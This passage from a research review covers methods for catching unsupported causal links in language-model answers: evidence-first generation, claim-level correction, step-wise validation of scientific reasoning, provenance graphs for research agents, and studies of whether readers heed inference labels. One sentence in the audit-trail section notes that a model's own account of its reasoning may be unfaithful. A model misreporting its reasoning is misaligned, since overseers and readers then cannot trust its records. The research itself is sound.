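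If an unsupported link could change a decision, such as that of a council considering evening staff, the writer should look for evidence first, and mark the link as unsupported if they find none. If nobody needs the explanation, deleting the link is enough.

### Selecting the evidence before writing

Other methods try to keep unsupported content out of the answer in the first place. The simplest is an instruction, such as the rule against unstated causes in Asgari and colleagues' prompt. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, change the order of work instead:

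1. A model selects relevant passages from the source documents and copies them out.
2. It groups the passages into ordered clusters, one for each planned sentence.
3. It writes each sentence from its cluster, with the earlier sentences in view.

Each cluster then serves as the citation for its sentence. In question answering, this reduced the average cited text from 2,153 tokens to 48.

Human raters compared the method with ALCE's prompting method, which cites whole documents. Both methods used Google's Gemini model. The raters judged a version of the method that combined steps 2 and 3 in one prompt.

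| Task | Sentences fully supported: select first / ALCE | Seconds to check a text: select first / ALCE |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 94.4% / 87.6% | 35 / 59 |
| Summarizing several documents | 79.9% / 89.3% | 22 / 47 |

Checking was much faster in both tasks, but support was worse in summaries. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the selected passages. The model had apparently taken facts from the surrounding text.

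The raters judged whole sentences, so there is no separate figure for links. The method can also add unsupported links in step 3. If the longer hours and the rise in visits are in one cluster, the model can join them with "as a result". It can also do this when they are in separate clusters, because it writes each sentence to follow from the previous one. Slobodkin and colleagues found that about 30% of 113 sentences were more cohesive when the model could see the earlier text, including 7% with better connectives. They judged how well the text read, not whether the sources supported the connectives. A stricter version could allow a causal connective only if the cluster contains a passage that states the cause.

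### Correcting a finished answer

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use FactReasoner's network of probabilities to decide what to rewrite:

1. Split the answer into claims, retrieve passages, and calculate each claim's probability.
2. Label a claim true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5.
3. Give a language model the original answer, the false and unverified claims, and the passages connected to the false ones.
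4. Have the model correct the false claims and omit the unverified ones.
5. Score the new answer, and keep it only if its factual precision has risen. Repeat until precision reaches a target or stops improving.

The researchers tested this on 200 answers from VELI5, a dataset they built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the dataset's answers came from the forum, and a model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. Across four language models, average precision rose by 0.21. With Mixtral, it rose from 0.70 to 0.93.

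That gain is less impressive given that asking a model to correct the answer from its own knowledge, without retrieved passages, raised precision by 0.17. The final scores also came from the same assessor and language model that had guided the corrections, so the method was partly optimizing for the measure used to evaluate it.

People checked 30 of the corrected answers, which had originally averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. The method fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones, or about 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. In another test, the researchers ran the method on 100 claims that were already true. An automatic judge found that the output kept the original meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral but only 60% with Llama.

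None of these tests measured links separately. As with FactReasoner, the treatment of a link depends on how the splitter divides the text into claims. If the splitter keeps the link as a claim and no passage addresses it, the method deletes it as unverified. If the splitter drops the link, the method doesn't flag it for the rewriting model, and "as a result" can stay in the text. The rewriting model can also add new links when it smooths over a deletion by joining the remaining facts with another "because".

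### Correcting scientific reasoning step by step

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, correct scientific answers while the model is writing and filter them afterwards. Their method, Scientific Feasibility Control, extends coherent factuality, in which each step must follow from what came before, by also requiring each step to be correct. It works like this:

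1. The model writes one step.
2. Validators give the step a risk score. They check it against physical laws, judge its logic and plausibility, and compare the text with any equations or pictures. The highest of the three weighted scores counts.
3. If the risk is below a threshold, the step joins the verified context. Otherwise the model discards it and tries again from that context.
4. An algorithm records which earlier steps each new step depends on.
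5. Conformal prediction sets the threshold for a final filter, as in Rubin-Toles and colleagues' method.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures, the method answered 50.1% of the problems correctly, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. "Scientific validity" was 91.7%, compared with 76.8%. At a target of 90% factuality, the filter kept 80% of the claims, while methods that treat claims independently kept 65%. Each problem took an average of 2.16 generation attempts, 16.36 validation checks and 53 seconds.

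It is unclear what produced the improvement, because Mo and colleagues name Doubao as their base model but report scores without their method that are identical to GPT-4's. On competition mathematics, the method scored 48.9%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.2%.

Modelling the dependencies between steps did not clearly help either. Without the dependency graph, the system scored higher on PhyX in both accuracy (53.1%) and validity (92.1%). On the other two datasets in that comparison, removing the graph changed the results by less than one percentage point. The validity score combines correctness with whether each step follows from earlier ones, so it does not measure the error rate for links alone.

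The method would also be risky for ordinary causal explanations, because it assumes that additional facts, such as the opening of the bus stop, never undermine a conclusion. But it would be less likely than CoT-Bridge to invent a missing step, since it can discard a bad inference instead of filling the gap before it.

### Audit trails for research agents

Instead of repairing the answer, a research agent could keep a record that lets readers find weak links themselves. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose recording a graph with three types of entry:

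- **Sources**, with an address, the relevant excerpt and the time of retrieval.
- **Reasoning steps**, with the inference in words, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it.
- **Claims**, with their position in the report.

Connections between entries show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each "supports" connection also has a strength from 0 to 1. A reader who doubted the library link could trace it to an inductive step, see that the step used only the two facts, and find the bus stop among the retrieved sources.

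Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of such a record:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim-source pairs in which the source entails the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim |

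These measures would not isolate the library link. It has a complete path to its sources, so it counts in full towards coverage. It fails on soundness, but so would a correct sentence that combines two sources, because the formula treats each source separately. The bus stop does not contradict anything, so omitting it leaves contradiction transparency unchanged. A fifth measure, the share of reasoning steps that follow from their inputs, would be more useful.

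There is little evidence yet that the proposal works. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate it with a constructed example in which coverage rises from 0.33 to 1 and soundness from 0.25 to 1, but they report no test with a working agent or readers. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that builds a similar graph as it works, including connections that record when it derived one claim from another. These connections don't establish that the derivations were sound. A model's own account of its reasoning may also be as unfaithful as a citation added afterwards.

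### If explanation needs inference

One objection to removing unsupported links is that an explanation has to go beyond the recorded facts. The council asked why visits rose, and an answer that lists only the hours, the bus stop and the 18% rise leaves the council to work out the reason itself.

The objection holds for deletion, but a writer can instead keep an inference and label it. Labeling works only if the model can identify its own inferences and readers pay attention to the labels.

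In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to cite source sentences for each sentence it writes and to label the relation as quotation, compression or inference. An automatic judge scored the citations and labels from 0 to 5.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

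All three did badly on inference, partly because a model scored 0 if it never used a label that the reference answer contained. Even a perfect score would not solve the problem, because "inference" in this scheme means a conclusion that the sources support. The annotators discarded answers with unsupported conclusions, so the training data has no label for a guess like the one in the library answer.

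### Whether readers heed labels

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. In it, 26 NASA researchers edited two model-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration, and could question a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, the interface compared each claim in the chatbot's answers with the claims and evidence in the papers, and showed which claims lacked support and what the answer had left out. For the other, it showed ordinary source passages.

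The detailed interface lowered trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants didn't edit more. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, their final texts scored 0.75 with the detailed interface and 0.73 with the ordinary one, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also found the detailed interface harder to use. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes. One participant doubted some of the chatbot's output but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

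This result suggests that making people more sceptical is not enough to make them act, but it doesn't prove that readers ignore labels. The labels were on the chatbot's answers, not on the drafts that participants were editing. The measure also counted changed words, so someone who removed one crucial false claim would appear to have done almost nothing.

Readers may also respond to a mark without considering what it means. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. A label such as "inferred from two sources" could also raise trust if readers notice "two sources" and skip "inferred".

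Adding a justification could make this worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, model-written explanations helped people reach a verdict quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* warns that explaining why a correlation might exist can lead readers to believe it is causal. If the chatbot added that longer hours suit people who work during the day, readers might find its inference more convincing, although the evidence would be no better.

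More encouragingly, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that people who saw a graded indicator of how much evidence supported a text were better at telling true from hallucinated text than people who saw no label or a plain AI label. But such an indicator might give the library answer a high score, since both of its facts are well supported.

Labeling an unsupported link in the sentence itself probably helps. Some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said that even clicking through to a source felt like too much effort, so they would be unlikely to open a separate panel of inferences. With a sentence such as "The source does not explain the rise," readers can see what is missing without clicking.

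None of these experiments labelled a link as the model's own inference. Researchers could test this directly by giving council staff the library answer with either "as a result" or the marked inference, then asking whether they would keep the evening staff. The test should also include answers with well-supported causes, because a label that made people doubt every cause would not help them decide.
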